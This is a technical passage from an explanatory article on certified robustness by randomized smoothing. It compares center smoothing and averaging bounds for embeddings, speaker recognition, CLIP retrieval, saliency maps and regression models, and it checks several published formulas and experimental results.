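Center smoothing could make a similar saving, though not with Kumar and Goldstein's version of Certify. At $m = 100$ their safety margin alone is 16 percentage points, so $q$ exceeds 1 even at $h = 1$. A direct binomial calculation avoids this. With $\Delta = 0.2$, 67 outputs are enough to choose a center and 100 more to certify it at $h = 1$, if $\hat R$ is the largest of the 100 distances. This could reduce BigGAN's generation time from three minutes to about two seconds. The certified radius would usually be larger, and each of an attacker's attempts could have up to a 0.5% chance of exceeding it.

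## Embeddings and attribution maps: center smoothing against averaging

Encoders, the networks that compute embeddings, usually scale every embedding to length 1 because later steps compare only directions. A guarantee for averages needs a limit on how extreme the outputs can be, and this scaling provides one, so mean smoothing is a serious alternative to center smoothing for embeddings.

### How fast an average can move

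Let $g(x) = \mathbb E[f(x+\delta)]$ be the average output under Gaussian noise, and suppose that no output of $f$ is longer than 1. Then, for every $x'$ within $\epsilon$ of $x$,

$$\|g(x) - g(x')\|_2 \le \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma} .$$

*Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning* (Pautov, Kuznetsova and colleagues, 2022) proved this for outputs of length exactly 1, and its argument also covers shorter outputs. The argument bounds how fast the average changes as the input moves in a direction $v$ of length 1.

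1. The noise cloud moves with the input. Noisy inputs ahead of its middle gain weight in the average and those behind it lose weight, in proportion to their distance $\delta \cdot v$ from the middle. The average therefore changes at the rate $\mathbb E[f(x+\delta)\,(\delta\cdot v)]/\sigma^2$.
2. No output is longer than 1, so the length of this vector is at most $\mathbb E|\delta\cdot v|/\sigma^2$.
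3. The number $\delta\cdot v$ follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, however many dimensions the input has. Its average size is $\sqrt{2/\pi}\,\sigma$, or about $0.80\sigma$, so the speed is at most $0.80/\sigma$.
4. This speed limit applies everywhere on the straight line from $x$ to $x'$, and multiplying it by the distance gives the bound.

Suppose an encoder returns one vector on one side of a plane and the opposite vector on the other side. Its average output changes at the maximum possible rate at the plane and more slowly further away. Over a distance of $h\sigma$, the exact limit on how far the average can move is $2(2\Phi(h/2) - 1)$, which matches Wolf's bound for mean smoothing with outputs of length 1.

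### Both methods on the same case

With a noise level of 0.5 and an input radius of 0.25, the average moves by at most about 0.40. This bound is useful because two embeddings of length 1 can be 2 apart, and computing it doesn't require running the encoder. Center smoothing gives a bound of $3\hat R$, which is smaller only if $\hat R$ is below about 0.13, or an angle of about 7.6 degrees between vectors of length 1. At $h = 0.5$ and $\Delta = 0.05$, the ball has to hold about 73% of the outputs, so center smoothing gives the better bound if roughly that share of the noisy embeddings lies within 7.6 degrees of the center.

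The next table repeats the comparison for more noise-sensitive settings. It uses the exact limit for averages, so the first bound is 0.39 instead of 0.40, and it does not account for sampling error.

| $h$ | Bound for the average | $\hat R$ at which center smoothing equals it | Share of outputs in the ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.13 (8 degrees) | 73% |
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.26 (15 degrees) | 87% |
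| 2 | 1.37 | 0.46 (26 degrees) | 98% |

Averaging has a clear advantage when the outputs disagree. Suppose an encoder returns embedding A for 60% of the noisy copies and embedding B, at right angles to A and 1.41 away, for the other 40%. At $h = 0.5$, a ball around A has to include B, so the certified output radius is an uninformative 4.2. Under the Gaussian bound, A's share can fall only to 40%, so the average moves by at most 0.28.

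However, the average lies 34 degrees from A and 56 degrees from B, and if these embeddings belong to two different people, it may represent neither. It is also shorter than 1, and the shorter a vector is, the more a given move can turn it. If the average has length 0.9, a move of 0.40 turns it by at most 26 degrees. At length 0.5 the limit is 53 degrees, and below 0.40 the move could reverse its direction.

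The bound for averages also requires outputs that can be added and a known limit on their length, whereas center smoothing requires only a distance between outputs. If the limit is $M$ instead of 1, the bound grows by a factor of $M$. The average must also be estimated from samples, but for outputs of length 1, the typical error with $n$ samples is at most $1/\sqrt n$ in any number of dimensions, so ten thousand samples give the average to within about 0.01.

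### From a distance to the nearest reference vector

A recognition system stores a reference vector for each person or category and picks the one nearest to the new embedding. If the embedding is certified to move by at most $\epsilon_2$, the distance to the nearest reference grows by at most $\epsilon_2$ and the distance to every other reference shrinks by at most $\epsilon_2$. The nearest reference therefore stays the same if $\epsilon_2$ is less than half the gap between the two smallest distances. This argument uses only the triangle inequality, so it works for center smoothing with any metric.

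Euclidean geometry allows larger moves. Let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be the distances from $g(x)$ to the nearest reference and to another one, and let $D$ be the distance between these two references. The points that are equally far from both references form a flat boundary, and the distance from $g(x)$ to it is

$$\gamma = \frac{d_2^2 - d_1^2}{2D} .$$

Pautov and colleagues divide $\gamma$ by the bound on how fast the average embedding can change with the input, which gives a certified input radius of $\sqrt{\pi/2}\,\sigma\gamma$. Suppose the average embedding is 0.6 from its nearest reference and 1.0 from the next, and these references are 0.8 apart. Then $\gamma$ is 0.4, twice what the triangle inequality alone guarantees. At a noise level of 0.5, the certified radius is 0.25.

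The published formula squares the distance between the references in the denominator, but the derivation does not. In the example, this raises the radius from 0.25 to 0.31. The formula also considers only the two nearest references, but a more distant reference can have a closer boundary. If a third reference is 1.01 from the average embedding, on the opposite side from the nearest one, its boundary is only about 0.2 away, and the correct radius is about 0.13. Checking every reference fixes this without running the encoder again.

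Pautov and colleagues tested the method on few-shot classification, in which a model must recognize categories it did not see in training. Each reference is the average embedding of one or five labelled examples. They certified 500 images from each of three collections, including one of bird photographs, mostly at a noise level of 1.0. The method gave no answer for between 1.2% and 3.8% of the images, because even 500,000 samples were not enough to determine which reference was nearest. Most images needed fewer than 10,000 samples. On the bird photographs, certifying a small network with four convolutional layers took 0.04 seconds per image with batches of 1,000 samples and about 5 seconds with batches of 100,000.

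### Speaker recognition

In 2025, Korzh, Karimov and colleagues, in *Certification of Speaker Recognition Models to Additive Perturbations*, applied the same idea to voices. Their system stores one reference vector per speaker and assigns each new recording to the nearest one. For references of length 1, their certified radius is

$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\left(\frac{1+\gamma}{2}\right) .$$

The researchers look only at the embedding's position between the two references, a single number between $-1$ and 1, instead of limiting how far the whole embedding can move. They rescale this number to lie between 0 and 1 and apply the Gaussian bound directly. In the earlier example, this raises the radius from 0.251 to 0.262. The two formulas nearly agree for small $\gamma$, which fits the researchers' report of a "marginal improvement" over Pautov and colleagues. However, that comparison used the formula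 with the squared denominator, and the new method also checks only the two nearest references.

Korzh and colleagues tested two encoders, ECAPA-TDNN and Pyannote. In the default test, the system matched three seconds of new audio to one of 1,118 speakers, with five recordings for each reference and a noise level of 0.01. Without smoothing, ECAPA-TDNN identified 95.0% of the recordings correctly and Pyannote 88.3%. Certifying one recording took about 120 seconds with ECAPA-TDNN and 30 seconds with Pyannote. Smoothing made the embeddings somewhat worse at telling speakers apart. The equal error rate, where the rates of false acceptance and false rejection are the same, rose from 0.34% to 0.89% for ECAPA-TDNN and from 1.17% to 1.40% for Pyannote.

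The certified perturbations are tiny. At the default noise level, the plots of certified accuracy cover radii up to about 0.006. In their 2024 preprint, Korzh and colleagues assume sound values between $-1$ and 1. Three seconds of audio at 16,000 values per second contain 48,000 values, so a change of size 0.006 spread evenly over them moves each by less than one step of a 16-bit recording. The smoothed system withstood much larger attacks in practice, but the researchers warn that stronger attacks exist.

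The stated confidence is also a problem. Each distance estimate is allowed a 0.1% chance of failure, and the certificate needs all 1,119 estimates to hold, so the researchers' formula gives an overall error probability of 67%. The real error rate is probably far lower, because Hoeffding's inequality is conservative. Guaranteeing an overall error of 0.1% would require a failure probability of about one in a million per estimate, which would widen the margins by around 40%.

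If all the speakers are known in advance, one can train a classifier and smooth its class probabilities instead. Korzh and colleagues found that this gave larger certified radii. With the embedding method, however, adding a speaker requires only a new reference vector, not a new classifier.

### A bound that measures the encoder

The speed limit for averages assumes the worst possible encoder. Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, derived a bound that improves when the encoder tolerates noise well. They take the cosine similarity between the clean embedding $f(x)$ and the embedding of each noisy copy, and average it over the noise. Their score $S$ is this average rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so an average cosine of 0.8 gives $S = 0.9$. For every $x'$ within $\epsilon$ of $x$,

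$$\cos\left(g(x'), f(x)\right) \ge 2\,\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(S) - \frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\right) - 1,$$

provided that the right-hand side is positive.

The proof extends the Gaussian bound from yes/no events to scores between 0 and 1. One way to see why this works is to treat each noisy copy's score as the probability that a coin lands heads. "Heads" is then an event with probability $S$, and the bound limits how far that probability can fall. Converting back from scores gives a lower limit on the inner product of $g(x')$ and $f(x)$. Since $g(x')$ has length at most 1, dividing by its length to get the cosine cannot lower a positive value.

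At a noise level of 0.5, an input radius of 0.25 and an average cosine of 0.8, the bound is 0.57, or an angle of 56 degrees. The inner product with the clean embedding falls by at most 0.23, compared with 0.40 under the speed limit.

This bound compares the smoothed embedding of the attacked input, $g(x')$, with the original encoder's embedding of the clean input, $f(x)$. Smoothing alone changes the embedding, so the bound is below 1 even without an attack. This comparison is useful if the next component is designed for the original embeddings, but less useful for measuring how far an attack can move the smoothed model's output. In the same example, the clean average has length at least 0.8, so the bound of Pautov and colleagues limits the angle between the clean and attacked averages to 30 degrees.

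The formula also suits speaker verification, which asks whether a recording comes from one particular person. Korzh and colleagues say their method cannot certify this task because the method compares two references. One could replace $f(x)$ with the person's stored reference and accept the recording if the inner product exceeds a threshold. With an inner product of 0.8, a threshold of 0.5 and a noise level of 0.01, the acceptance would hold for perturbations of up to 0.006.

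### The gap between certificate and attack

Most encoders were not trained on heavily noisy images, so their scores are low. Xia and colleagues leave the encoder unchanged and add two small networks. A denoiser cleans each noisy image before it reaches the encoder, and a mapper then moves the resulting embedding closer to the clean one. At a noise level of 0.5, the researchers measured the radius within which the cosine provably stays at or above 0.5. They also ran two attacks on the smoothed encoders, with full access to the encoder and both added networks. The last two columns show how often the cosine stayed above 0.5 under the stronger attack.

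| Encoder | Average certified radius, encoder alone | With added networks | Survived attack of size 2 | Survived attack of size 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.101 | 0.455 | 98.0% | 58.2% |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.134 | 0.514 | 97.0% | 45.8% |
| EVA-CLIP | 0.009 | 0.363 | 30.2% | 5.0% |

An image needs an average cosine of about 0.62 for a certified radius of 0.101, and about 0.89 for a radius of 0.455. The researchers trained the added networks on images from the same 50 ImageNet categories they used for testing, so the improvement may be smaller for other images.

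For CLIP with the added networks, only 0.8% of the images are certified at radius 0.75, yet the attack failed on 98% of them at radius 2. At radius 8 it succeeded on 94.6%, so the true radius for a typical image lies between about 0.5 and 8. The certificate also poorly predicts how an encoder fares under attack. EVA-CLIP's average certified radius is only 20% below CLIP's, but the attack succeeded far more often on EVA-CLIP at radius 2.

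Xia and colleagues computed the certified radii from scores estimated with 10,000 samples per image. They use a lower confidence bound for their randomized-smoothing baseline, but compute their own radii from the estimated score itself. Subtracting a Hoeffding margin with 99.9% confidence would reduce a radius of 0.455 to about 0.38. A sharper inequality would probably reduce it much less, because the cosines for one image are unlikely to vary widely.

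### Certifying which caption matches an image

CLIP also computes embeddings of text, and a search system can match an image to the caption with the most similar embedding. Let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be the cosines between the clean image and two captions, with $a_1$ the larger, and let $\rho$ be the cosine between the captions. The best caption stays ahead of the other if the attacked embedding's cosine with the clean one remains above

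$$\sqrt{1 - \frac{(a_1 - a_2)^2}{2(1-\rho)}} .$$

This is the cosine of the angle between the clean embedding and the nearest direction in which the captions tie. Xia and colleagues calculate it for every competing caption and use the highest value as the threshold. They then set their bound equal to this threshold and solve for $\epsilon$ to get the certified radius.

The requirement is strict. If the image's cosines with the two captions are 0.7 and 0.4, and the captions' cosine with each other is 0.5, the threshold is 0.954. An average cosine of 0.98 under noise then certifies a radius of 0.17 at a noise level of 0.5, but an average of 0.89 gives no certificate. Korzh and colleagues' approach can do better because it considers only movement towards the other caption. If the noise shortens the average embedding to a length of 0.89 without changing its direction, their formula still certifies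 a radius of 0.17. But it needs the captions in every calculation, while the score $S$ depends only on the image and the encoder.

Without smoothing, CLIP's top match was correct for 56.1% of the images in COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. At a noise level of 0.25, Xia and colleagues certified a correct match for 10.8% of the images at radius 0.25. The average certified radius was 0.100. Many COCO captions resemble one another, so the best caption often scores only slightly higher than the next.

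ImageNet classification was easier. The researchers trained a small classifier on the embeddings and certified its output vector in the same way. With CLIP at a noise level of 0.5, the average certified radius was 0.82, almost the same as the 0.83 from ordinary randomized smoothing. The classifier can ignore changes in the embedding that do not affect its categories.

Xia and colleagues also smoothed the image encoder of LLaVA 1.5, a model that answers questions about images, using only 8 noisy copies per image. Under one strong attack, the model's classification accuracy rose from 3.8% to 70.4% with averaging alone and to 87.2% with the added networks. These results are not guaranteed, because the attack could make changes far larger than any of the certificates cover. It could change each pixel value by up to 16 of 255 brightness steps, which allows a Euclidean size of about 24 for a colour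 picture of 224 by 224 pixels. The certificate also covers only the encoder, not the language model that writes the answer.

### A direct test on attribution maps

An attribution map shows which pixels influenced a prediction. The simplest kind, the saliency map, measures how much the model's output changes with a small change in each pixel. An attacker can alter an image so that the prediction stays the same but the map changes, giving a doctor or investigator a misleading explanation.

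In *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions*, Wang and Kong (2024) applied center smoothing to saliency maps for MNIST digits from a network trained to resist attacks on its attribution maps. They used $h = 1$ and cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity).

| Input radius | Certified distance | Largest angle it allows | Largest angle with angular distance |
|---|---|---|---|
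| 0.1 | 1.207 | 102 degrees | 85 degrees |
| 0.2 | 1.729 | 137 degrees | 103 degrees |
| 0.3 | 1.843 | 147 degrees | 106 degrees |
| 0.4 | 1.907 | 155 degrees | 108 degrees |
| 0.5 | 1.998 | 176 degrees | 111 degrees |

Wang and Kong consider only cosines from 0 to 1, for which the distance cannot exceed 1, so they call these bounds trivial. But saliency maps contain positive and negative values, so the cosine can be as low as $-1$ and the distance as high as 2. On this scale the bounds each exclude some maps, though the last excludes only those within 4 degrees of the exact opposite. If a heat map shows only absolute values, as many do, the largest distance is 1 and all five bounds are uninformative.

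The last column of the table shows what the same samples would give with angular distance, assuming that Wang and Kong used the factor of 10 from Kumar and Goldstein's relaxed bound. At an input radius of 0.1, $\hat R$ is 0.1207, or an angle of 28 degrees. Angles obey the ordinary triangle inequality, so the center can turn by at most three times that angle. The choice of distance therefore made the bounds weaker than necessary, but even the improved bounds are too weak to show that an explanation is stable.

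Wang and Kong's own method averages the maps over noise that is uniform inside a ball of radius $r$. It assumes that no map is longer than a known $M$. Moving the input shifts the ball, and only the parts of the old and new balls that do not overlap can change the average. If $V$ is the combined volume of those parts divided by the volume of one ball, the average moves by at most $MV$, and the argument is sound up to this point.

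They then state that the cosine between the old and new averages is at least

$$\frac{\|g(x)\|_2}{\sqrt{\|g(x)\|_2^2 + M^2V^2}} .$$

That would be correct if the change in the average were at right angles to the average. A change that points partly backwards turns the average further, and one longer than the average can reverse it. Suppose the map equals $u$ everywhere inside the original ball and $-u$ outside it. Once the balls overlap by less than half, the new average points the opposite way and the cosine is $-1$, although the formula gives a positive number. For MNIST images and an attack of size 0.5, the overlap is about 5% even at the largest noise radius tested, 3.5.

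Their reported lower limits for the cosine are therefore not proven. On MNIST, for an ordinary network and an attack of size 0.5, these limits range from 0.30 to 0.51. They found no violations in 200,000 attacked images per setting, but this is evidence only about the attack they used. The results also concern integrated gradients, another kind of attribution map, so they are not directly comparable with the center-smoothing bounds.

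The limit on how far an average can move gives a correct bound on how far it can turn. If the average $g(x)$ can move by at most $a$ and is longer than $a$, it turns by at most the angle whose sine is $a/\|g(x)\|_2$. With Gaussian noise at $h = 0.5$, $a$ is about $0.40M$, so an average map of length $0.8M$ could turn by at most 30 degrees. But $M$ must be at least the length of the longest map that the network can produce for any input. If the average is shorter than $0.40M$, this bound doesn't limit its direction, but center smoothing still applies.

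## Why the certified distances are large

Even at the smallest input radius, center smoothing's certificates allowed saliency maps to turn by more than 100 degrees. A certified output radius can be large because the smoothed output can move that far, or because the proof overstates the movement. Four things enlarge the certified radius: the factor that multiplies $\hat R$, the worst-case assumption in the Gaussian bound, the high share of outputs that the ball must contain, and the noise.

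One example involves all four. Suppose that at some noise level, 97% of the noisy outputs lie within a distance of 1 from the center, and the other 3% form an equally compact cluster at a distance $D = 20$. With a million samples and $\Delta = 0.05$, the ball has to hold 87.1% of the outputs at $h = 1$, so it can leave out the small cluster. $\hat R$ is then at most 1 and the certified output radius at most 3, however far away the small cluster is. At $h = 2$ the ball has to hold 98.5% of the outputs, so it must include part of the small cluster. This raises $\hat R$ to about 20 and the certified output radius to about 60, or $3D$. The ball first has to include part of the small cluster at $h \approx 1.73$.

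### The factor of three

No attack can move the center by 60 in this example. If the base model returns only outputs in the two clusters under noise around the clean input, the same is true around a perturbed input, because shifting Gaussian noise cannot make an impossible event possible. Smooth always returns one of the sampled outputs, so the center either stays in the main cluster or moves about 20 to the small one.

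The factor of three allows for outputs in new places, as in the earlier worst case with three positions on a line. Any rule that uses only $\hat R$ and must work for every distance needs this factor. But the samples contain more information than $\hat R$, which Kumar and Goldstein's certificate does not use. Suppose the outputs for a million fresh noisy copies all land in the two clusters. Then, with 99.5% confidence, at most about 5 in a million outputs fall outside them, and by the Gaussian bound an attack at $h = 2$ can raise that share to at most 0.8%. That is too few to move the center by 60.

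Using squared distances makes the certified distances even larger. For LPIPS, taking square roots lowers the factor just from 10 to 9, but a factor of 9 in LPIPS is only a factor of 3 in the underlying distance between image features. For cosine distance, measuring the angle instead helps more, as it did for the saliency maps.

### Two models with the same probability

At $h = 2$, the Gaussian bound allows the small cluster's share to rise from 3% to 54.7%, and a rise this large can occur. Suppose every noisy input that leads to the small cluster lies beyond a flat boundary $1.88\sigma$ from the clean input. An attack of size $2\sigma$ crosses the boundary and gives the small cluster a majority, so the center jumps. The certified distance is three times the length of that jump.

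Now suppose the 3% is split between two opposite sides, with 1.5% beyond a boundary $2.17\sigma$ away in each direction. An attack of size $2\sigma$ towards either boundary raises the small cluster's share to only 43.3%. The main cluster keeps 56.7%, which is more than the required 55%. Ignoring sampling error, $\hat R$ could therefore be 1 and the certified output radius 3 instead of 60.

The Gaussian bound uses only the 3%, so it treats these two models alike. They differ in the slope of the small cluster's share at the clean input, meaning how fast the share changes as the input moves. With one boundary, the share rises as the input moves towards it, but with a boundary on each side, the effects cancel and the slope is zero. The two-sided arrangement is the worst possible for a share of 3% and a slope of zero, so an estimate of the slope could support a proof.

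Cohen and colleagues showed that the Gaussian bound is the best possible given only the probability, so avoiding the loss requires knowing more about the model. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) uses the smoothness of the base classifier. The standard worst case is a score that jumps from 0 to 1 at a flat boundary. If the score can rise by at most $L$ per unit of distance, the worst case is instead a ramp of width $1/L$. For $L = 4$ and a noise level of 0.12, a smoothed score of one half can change at a rate of at most 2.8 per unit, compared with 3.3 for the jump. The advantage shrinks when the classifier is very confident or the noise is large.

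Proving a value for $L$ is difficult. For a ResNet-110 classifier trained with a noise level of 0.5, Delattre and colleagues searched near the input for the steepest change and estimated $L$ at 19. The simplest provable limit on $L$, the product of the limits of the network's layers, was about 10 billion. They therefore present their adjusted radii as estimates rather than guarantees.

On CIFAR-10, these estimates were closer than the standard certificates to the accuracy measured under attack. This supports the researchers' view that ignoring smoothness accounts for part of the gap. However, the attack did not directly target the smoothed classifier, and the researchers expect that this made the model look somewhat more robust than it is.

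Center smoothing could not use this adjustment as it stands, because an output counts as either inside a ball or outside it, with an abrupt change at the edge. It would need a gradual score, such as one that falls from 1 to 0 as the output leaves the ball.

### A few bad outputs

With a million samples, the ball can leave out about 13% of the noisy outputs at $h = 1$, 5% at $h = 1.5$ and 1.5% at $h = 2$. If a larger share of the outputs is bad, their distance determines the certificate.

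Part of this strictness comes from the sampling margin, which a direct binomial calculation would reduce. The rest comes from the Gaussian bound. At $h = 2$, any set of outputs with a share above 2.3% could gain a majority under attack for some base model, so any safe rule based on shares alone must account for every such set.

The best remedy is a base model that fails less often. If further training cut the small cluster's share from 3% to 1.4%, the certified output radius at $h = 2$ would fall from about 60 to at most 3. A modest improvement in the model can therefore shrink the certified radius greatly, but it can also have no effect if the share stays above the limit.

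A user can check whether rare outputs are the cause without running the network again. The distances that Certify collects depend on the noise level but not on the input radius, so the same sorted list gives $\hat R$ for every input radius until $q$ exceeds 1. These values all hold simultaneously with the stated confidence, because the inequality behind the sampling margin covers every quantile at once. A sudden jump in $\hat R$ as the input radius grows, like the one at $h \approx 1.73$ in the example, suggests a second cluster, while a steady rise suggests general scatter.

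### More noise, more scatter

A larger input radius requires either more noise or a higher $h$. In Kumar and Goldstein's experiments, a higher $h$ gave smaller certificates.

The certified distances are large even for a model that simply copies its input. For an MNIST image, which has 784 pixel values, and an input radius of 1.0, the noise level at $h = 2$ is 0.5, and two noisy copies are typically about 20 apart. Smooth returns one of these copies, so $\hat R$ is about 20 and the certified output radius is about 60. At $h = 1$ the noise level is 1.0 and the certified output radius is about 116. Raising $h$ from 1 to 2 increases the share of copies that the ball must contain from 87.1% to 98.5%, but this hardly enlarges the ball because, with so many pixels, nearly all the copies are about equally far from the chosen one. The radius therefore almost halves when the noise does.

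The same attack would move the average of the copies by exactly 1.0. The certificate is so much larger because the noise acts on all 784 pixel values and the copying model removes none of it. The median certificates for Kumar and Goldstein's networks were much smaller, below 19.04 for Euclidean distance on MNIST at $h = 2$, so for a typical image the networks must have removed at least about two thirds of the scatter from this noise.

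The effect is weaker when the output is a single number. Suppose the output changes in proportion to the input along one direction. Ignoring sampling error, the certified output radius is 4.5 times the largest possible movement of the center at $h = 1$, 3.9 times at $h = 1.5$ and 3.6 times at $h = 2$. As $h$ rises further, the ratio approaches 3.

$h$ cannot rise indefinitely because $q$ eventually exceeds 1, and rare outputs can make the certificate useless at a much smaller $h$. Reducing the noise may also make these outputs rarer, so the best $h$ depends on what causes them.

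Suppose the user of the two-cluster model wants to certify attacks of size $2\sigma$ and doubles the noise to bring $h$ down to 1. If the small cluster comes from inputs beyond one flat boundary, its share rises from 3% to 17.4%. This is more than the ball can leave out, so the certified output radius remains about 60. No amount of extra noise helps here, because the attack can cross the boundary. If the small cluster instead comes from many small pockets scattered across the input space, its share may stay near 3%. The certificate then depends only on the main cluster, although the extra noise will probably widen that cluster.

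Some noise is unavoidable because the proof relies on overlap between the noisy versions of the clean and perturbed inputs. How much the noise scatters the outputs depends on the base model.

### Keeping several possible outputs

Center smoothing returns a single output even when there are good reasons for several. A driver waiting to turn left may go before an oncoming car or let it pass, and a program that predicts the driver's path should keep both possibilities. In August 2026, Figueiredo, Mathiesen and colleagues (2026) proposed a method for such models in *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions*. It works in three steps:

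1. Sort the noisy outputs into clusters.
2. Within each cluster, drop the highest and lowest values of each coordinate and average the rest.
3. Return one of these averages at random, with a probability equal to its cluster's share of the outputs.

Unlike center smoothing's certificate, this one gives a box for each cluster and a lower limit on the probability that the output for any permitted perturbed input falls inside one of the boxes. Figueiredo and colleagues obtain the limit by applying the Gaussian bound to each box and to the larger region around it, then searching for the least favourable combination of shares. The same boxes and regions must apply to every input within the radius.

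In the two-cluster example, this replaces a ball of radius 60 with two small boxes, but the guaranteed probability can be low. Suppose the boxes contain all the outputs, and the method uses 30 noisy copies and drops 40% of the values at each end. The theorem then guarantees an output in one of the boxes with a probability of about 81% at $h = 1$ but less than 10% at $h = 2$. The probability is so low because the theorem allows for attacks that move outputs out of both boxes to places where the base model never produced any. Figueiredo and colleagues describe tighter bounds as a direction for further research and note that additional clusters can weaken the guarantee.

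The tests used recordings of people deciding whether to turn left in a driving simulator. The base model takes 18 numbers describing a car's recent movement and predicts its position at 20 moments over the next two seconds. The tests compared clustered smoothing with plain averaging and with α-smoothing, a trimmed average without clusters that Rekavandi and colleagues introduced in 2024.

The experiment measured how far each method's predictions were from the base model's predictions on noisy inputs. The Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one must move probability to turn one distribution into another, averaged 3.80 for clustered smoothing, 4.70 for plain averaging and 5.18 for α-smoothing over 200 inputs. These distances are to the base model's predictions, not to the ground-truth distribution as the abstract says, so they do not measure how well the methods predict real drivers.

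A second test did use the drivers' real behaviour. A simulated car drove on if the method gave a probability above 95% that the other car would stay. The decision counted as risky if the other driver went. Clustered smoothing led to risky decisions in 2.5% of the 200 cases, plain averaging in 7.5% and α-smoothing in 16.5%. Averaging often hid the less likely behaviour and made the prediction too confident. However, a car that always waited would score 0%, so the risk rate alone does not show which method makes the best decisions.

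In the other experiment, a simulated four-rotor drone had to fly past obstacles through one of two gaps. Averaging the steering commands for the two gaps sends the drone towards the obstacle between them. In one simulation of 100 flights, the drone crashed 36 times with the original controller, 41 times with α-smoothing and 10 times with clustered smoothing. That is 76% fewer crashes with clustered smoothing than with α-smoothing, although the abstract reports a 90% reduction. The certificate covers each steering command separately, not the whole flight.

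Neither experiment included center smoothing. Center smoothing would avoid steering between the gaps, because it returns a command that the base model produced. But it would also discard the less common route, and the distance between the two commands could still increase its certified distance. Clustered smoothing keeps both routes but picks one at random, so two runs on the same input can give very different commands. Its certificate is useful if every box contains acceptable outputs, but much less useful if the output has to stay near its original value.

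### Using the variance and the slope

For models that return a single number, such as an age or an angle, Zhang and Frank (2026) found a way to use the slope. Their *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, published in July 2026, concerns mean smoothing. Let $C$ be the variance of the noisy outputs and $G$ the slope of the smoothed model at the clean input, measured in its steepest direction. For every $x'$ within $h\sigma$ of $x$, the average moves by at most

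$$h\sigma G + \sqrt{C - \sigma^2G^2}\;\sqrt{e^{h^2} - 1 - h^2} .$$

The formula splits the base model into a straight-line part and a remainder. An attack of size $h\sigma$ moves the average of the straight-line part by at most $h\sigma G$, and this part accounts for $\sigma^2G^2$ of the variance. The second term covers the worst possible arrangement of the remaining variance. If the model is a straight line, the remainder is zero and the bound is exact.

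In the two-cluster example, suppose the outputs are 0 and 20, and the inputs that produce 20 lie beyond one flat boundary. At $h = 1$, the formula limits the movement of the average to 4.0, and the true maximum is 3.2. At $h = 2$, it gives 24.8, which is useless because the outputs are never more than 20 apart. The exponential term makes the bound weak when the attack is large compared with the noise. Zhang and Frank also numerically solve a version that includes the mean and known limits on the output.

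The table compares the basic formula with α-smoothing on three functions of two variables, chosen so that the true radius could be computed numerically. Here the user sets the permitted output change, and each method certifies how large the input change may be, so a larger number is better. The numbers are averages over ten test points, with the best settings for each method.

| Function | Permitted output change | Certified input radius, variance and slope | Certified input radius, α-smoothing |
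|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl: squared distance from the origin | 0.2 | 0.114 | 0.073 |
| Bowl | 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.231 |
| Bend: zero, then a straight rise | 0.2 | 0.351 | 0.233 |
| Bend | 0.5 | 0.603 | 0.489 |
| Step: zero, a straight rise, then one | 0.2 | 0.241 | 0.102 |
| Step | 0.5 | 0.448 | 0.186 |

No certified radius exceeded the true radius. Zhang and Frank's table does not list the true radii, but one can calculate them for simple cases. At the point where the bend function starts to rise, with a noise level of 0.5 and a permitted change of 0.2, the true radius is 0.32, and the formula certifies 0.31 before any allowance for sampling error.

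Center smoothing gives a much looser bound on the same function. An attack of size 0.32 can move the center by at most 0.16, but the certified output radius is 1.15, about seven times as large. The function has no distant cluster of outputs and the attack is smaller than the noise, so the large gap does not depend on unusual outputs.

Zhang and Frank then certified a network that predicts how far an MNIST digit has been rotated. For a permitted change of 10 degrees, using the slope more than doubled the average certified input radius, from 0.090 to 0.210. α-smoothing reached 0.120, but this result is harder to compare because its guarantee is different. Both methods used a setting of 90%, which is the probability that the output stays in the accepted range for α-smoothing and the confidence in the estimates for the new method.

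In age estimation from photographs, with a permitted change of 6 years, center smoothing certified an average input radius of 2.152, compared with 0.817 for α-smoothing. Both methods used a noise level of 0.75, three quarters of the full brightness range. That much noise hides most of a face, and a model that predicts nearly the same age for everyone is easy to certify. A large radius is therefore useful only if the smoothed predictions remain accurate.

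The formula covers only averages of single numbers, but its main idea could help center smoothing. The share of outputs inside a ball is also an average, with each output inside counted as one and each output outside as zero. The slope of this share would tell the one-sided and two-sided models above apart, and about ten thousand samples should be enough to do this for inputs as small as MNIST digits.

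The statistical guarantee would need more work. Zhang and Frank use confidence intervals that are correct only in the limit of many samples, which they acknowledge as a limitation. The theory behind the interval for the slope also assumes that the slope is not zero, but a slope of zero would help center smoothing most.

### Measuring the gap with attacks

When no one can compute the true radius, an attack can put an upper limit on how loose a certificate is, because the true radius is no larger than the change the attack finds. Zhang and Frank attacked their smoothed rotation model on 100 digits at a noise level of 0.5, searching for the smallest input change that moved the prediction by more than 10 degrees. For 82 digits, the smallest change they found was on average 3.41 times the certified radius. A stronger attack might reduce this ratio.

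For the other 18 digits, the search reached its limit of 5.0 without a result. The average excludes these digits, whose ratios would have raised it considerably. For two digits, the attack succeeded inside the certified radius, in one case at 0.39 times that radius. Zhang and Frank attribute these two cases to estimation error and note that a 2% failure rate is below the 5% their confidence level allows.

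Kumar and Goldstein did not attack their smoothed models, so the gap is unmeasured for their reconstruction networks, image generator and face detector. The factor of seven for the bend function is not a valid estimate for these networks, because they have far more inputs and their outputs scatter differently.

A direct measurement would require an attack on Smooth itself, which runs the base model 20,000 times for each output at the default settings. An attacker could use a smaller, fixed set of noise vectors to search for a damaging input, then run Smooth on it with fresh noise. The test would also need a comparison without an attack, because Smooth's choice of center is random. For the model that copies an MNIST image, two runs on the same image at a noise level of 0.5 return outputs about 18 apart, and an attack of size 1.0 adds almost nothing to that distance.

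## What a certified distance tells a user

Even an exact bound is useful only if the user knows which changes it rules out. Suppose a hospital learns that an attack can move a reconstructed scan a distance of at most 4. Whether a tumor could vanish from the scan depends on how the hospital measures distance.

### Boxes and pixels

A certified distance is easiest to interpret for face boxes, because an 80% overlap means the same thing for every face. The box for an attacked image could still miss the bottom fifth of the box for the clean image, including the chin, but a user can picture that error and decide whether it matters.

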